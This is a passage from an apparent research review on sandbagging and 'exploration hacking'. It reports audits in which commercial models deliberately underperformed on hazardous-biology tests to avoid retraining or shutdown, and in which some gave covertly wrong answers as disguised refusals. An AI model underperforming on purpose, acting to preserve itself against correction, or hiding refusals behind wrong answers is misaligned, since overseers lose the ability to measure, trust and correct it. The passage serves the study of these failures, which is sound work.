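Demonstrations of the tested task are therefore an API customer's best chance of recovering a hidden skill, but the customer has no password to check the result with. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the skill, the demonstrations may be poor, or the lock may be more resistant to training. In *Exploration Hacking*, the models' private reasoning contained explicit plans to underperform, but an API customer may be unable to see such reasoning.

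### Do deployed models sandbag without such training?

The models in these experiments underperformed because researchers had trained or told them to. *Exploration Hacking* also examined whether commercial models do so on their own, by auditing models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers varied how much they told the models about a simulated RL run in which a high score on hazardous biology would lead to retraining or shutdown.

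The models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed when they learned only that they were in RL training. When the researchers gave them more information, encouraged them to think strategically and provided an explicit strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models could therefore carry out the plan, but the researchers had supplied most of it. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 likewise sandbagged on arithmetic mainly when a prompt gave it a conflicting goal.

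The models held back somewhat more often when they found the information themselves in files. Across 12 models and 240 trials for each level of information, a judging model classed 23.3% of the trials with the fullest files as exploration hacking and 17.9% of those with the sparsest. Even the lower rate isn't negligible, but the researchers had planted the files and designed the situation to provoke self-preservation. Many models discussed the training in their reasoning but didn't then underperform.

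Even with little information about the training, some models deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid revealing something harmful. This is closer to a disguised refusal than to an attempt to resist training, and it may matter more for tests of hazardous skills. A refusal count would miss it, and training a model to stop refusing openly might not remove it. Taylor and colleagues warn that training aimed only at explicit refusals could teach a model to underperform covertly. The audit covered released models, so it doesn't show how often API-tuned or helpful-only versions give such answers.

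The researchers also didn't put the commercial models through RL, so the audit can't show whether their underperformance would last. Occasional sandbagging probably wouldn't last. If a model held back in 18% of its attempts and succeeded in half of the rest, its overall success rate would be 41%, and more than 98% of its groups of eight attempts would contain a success for RL to reinforce.
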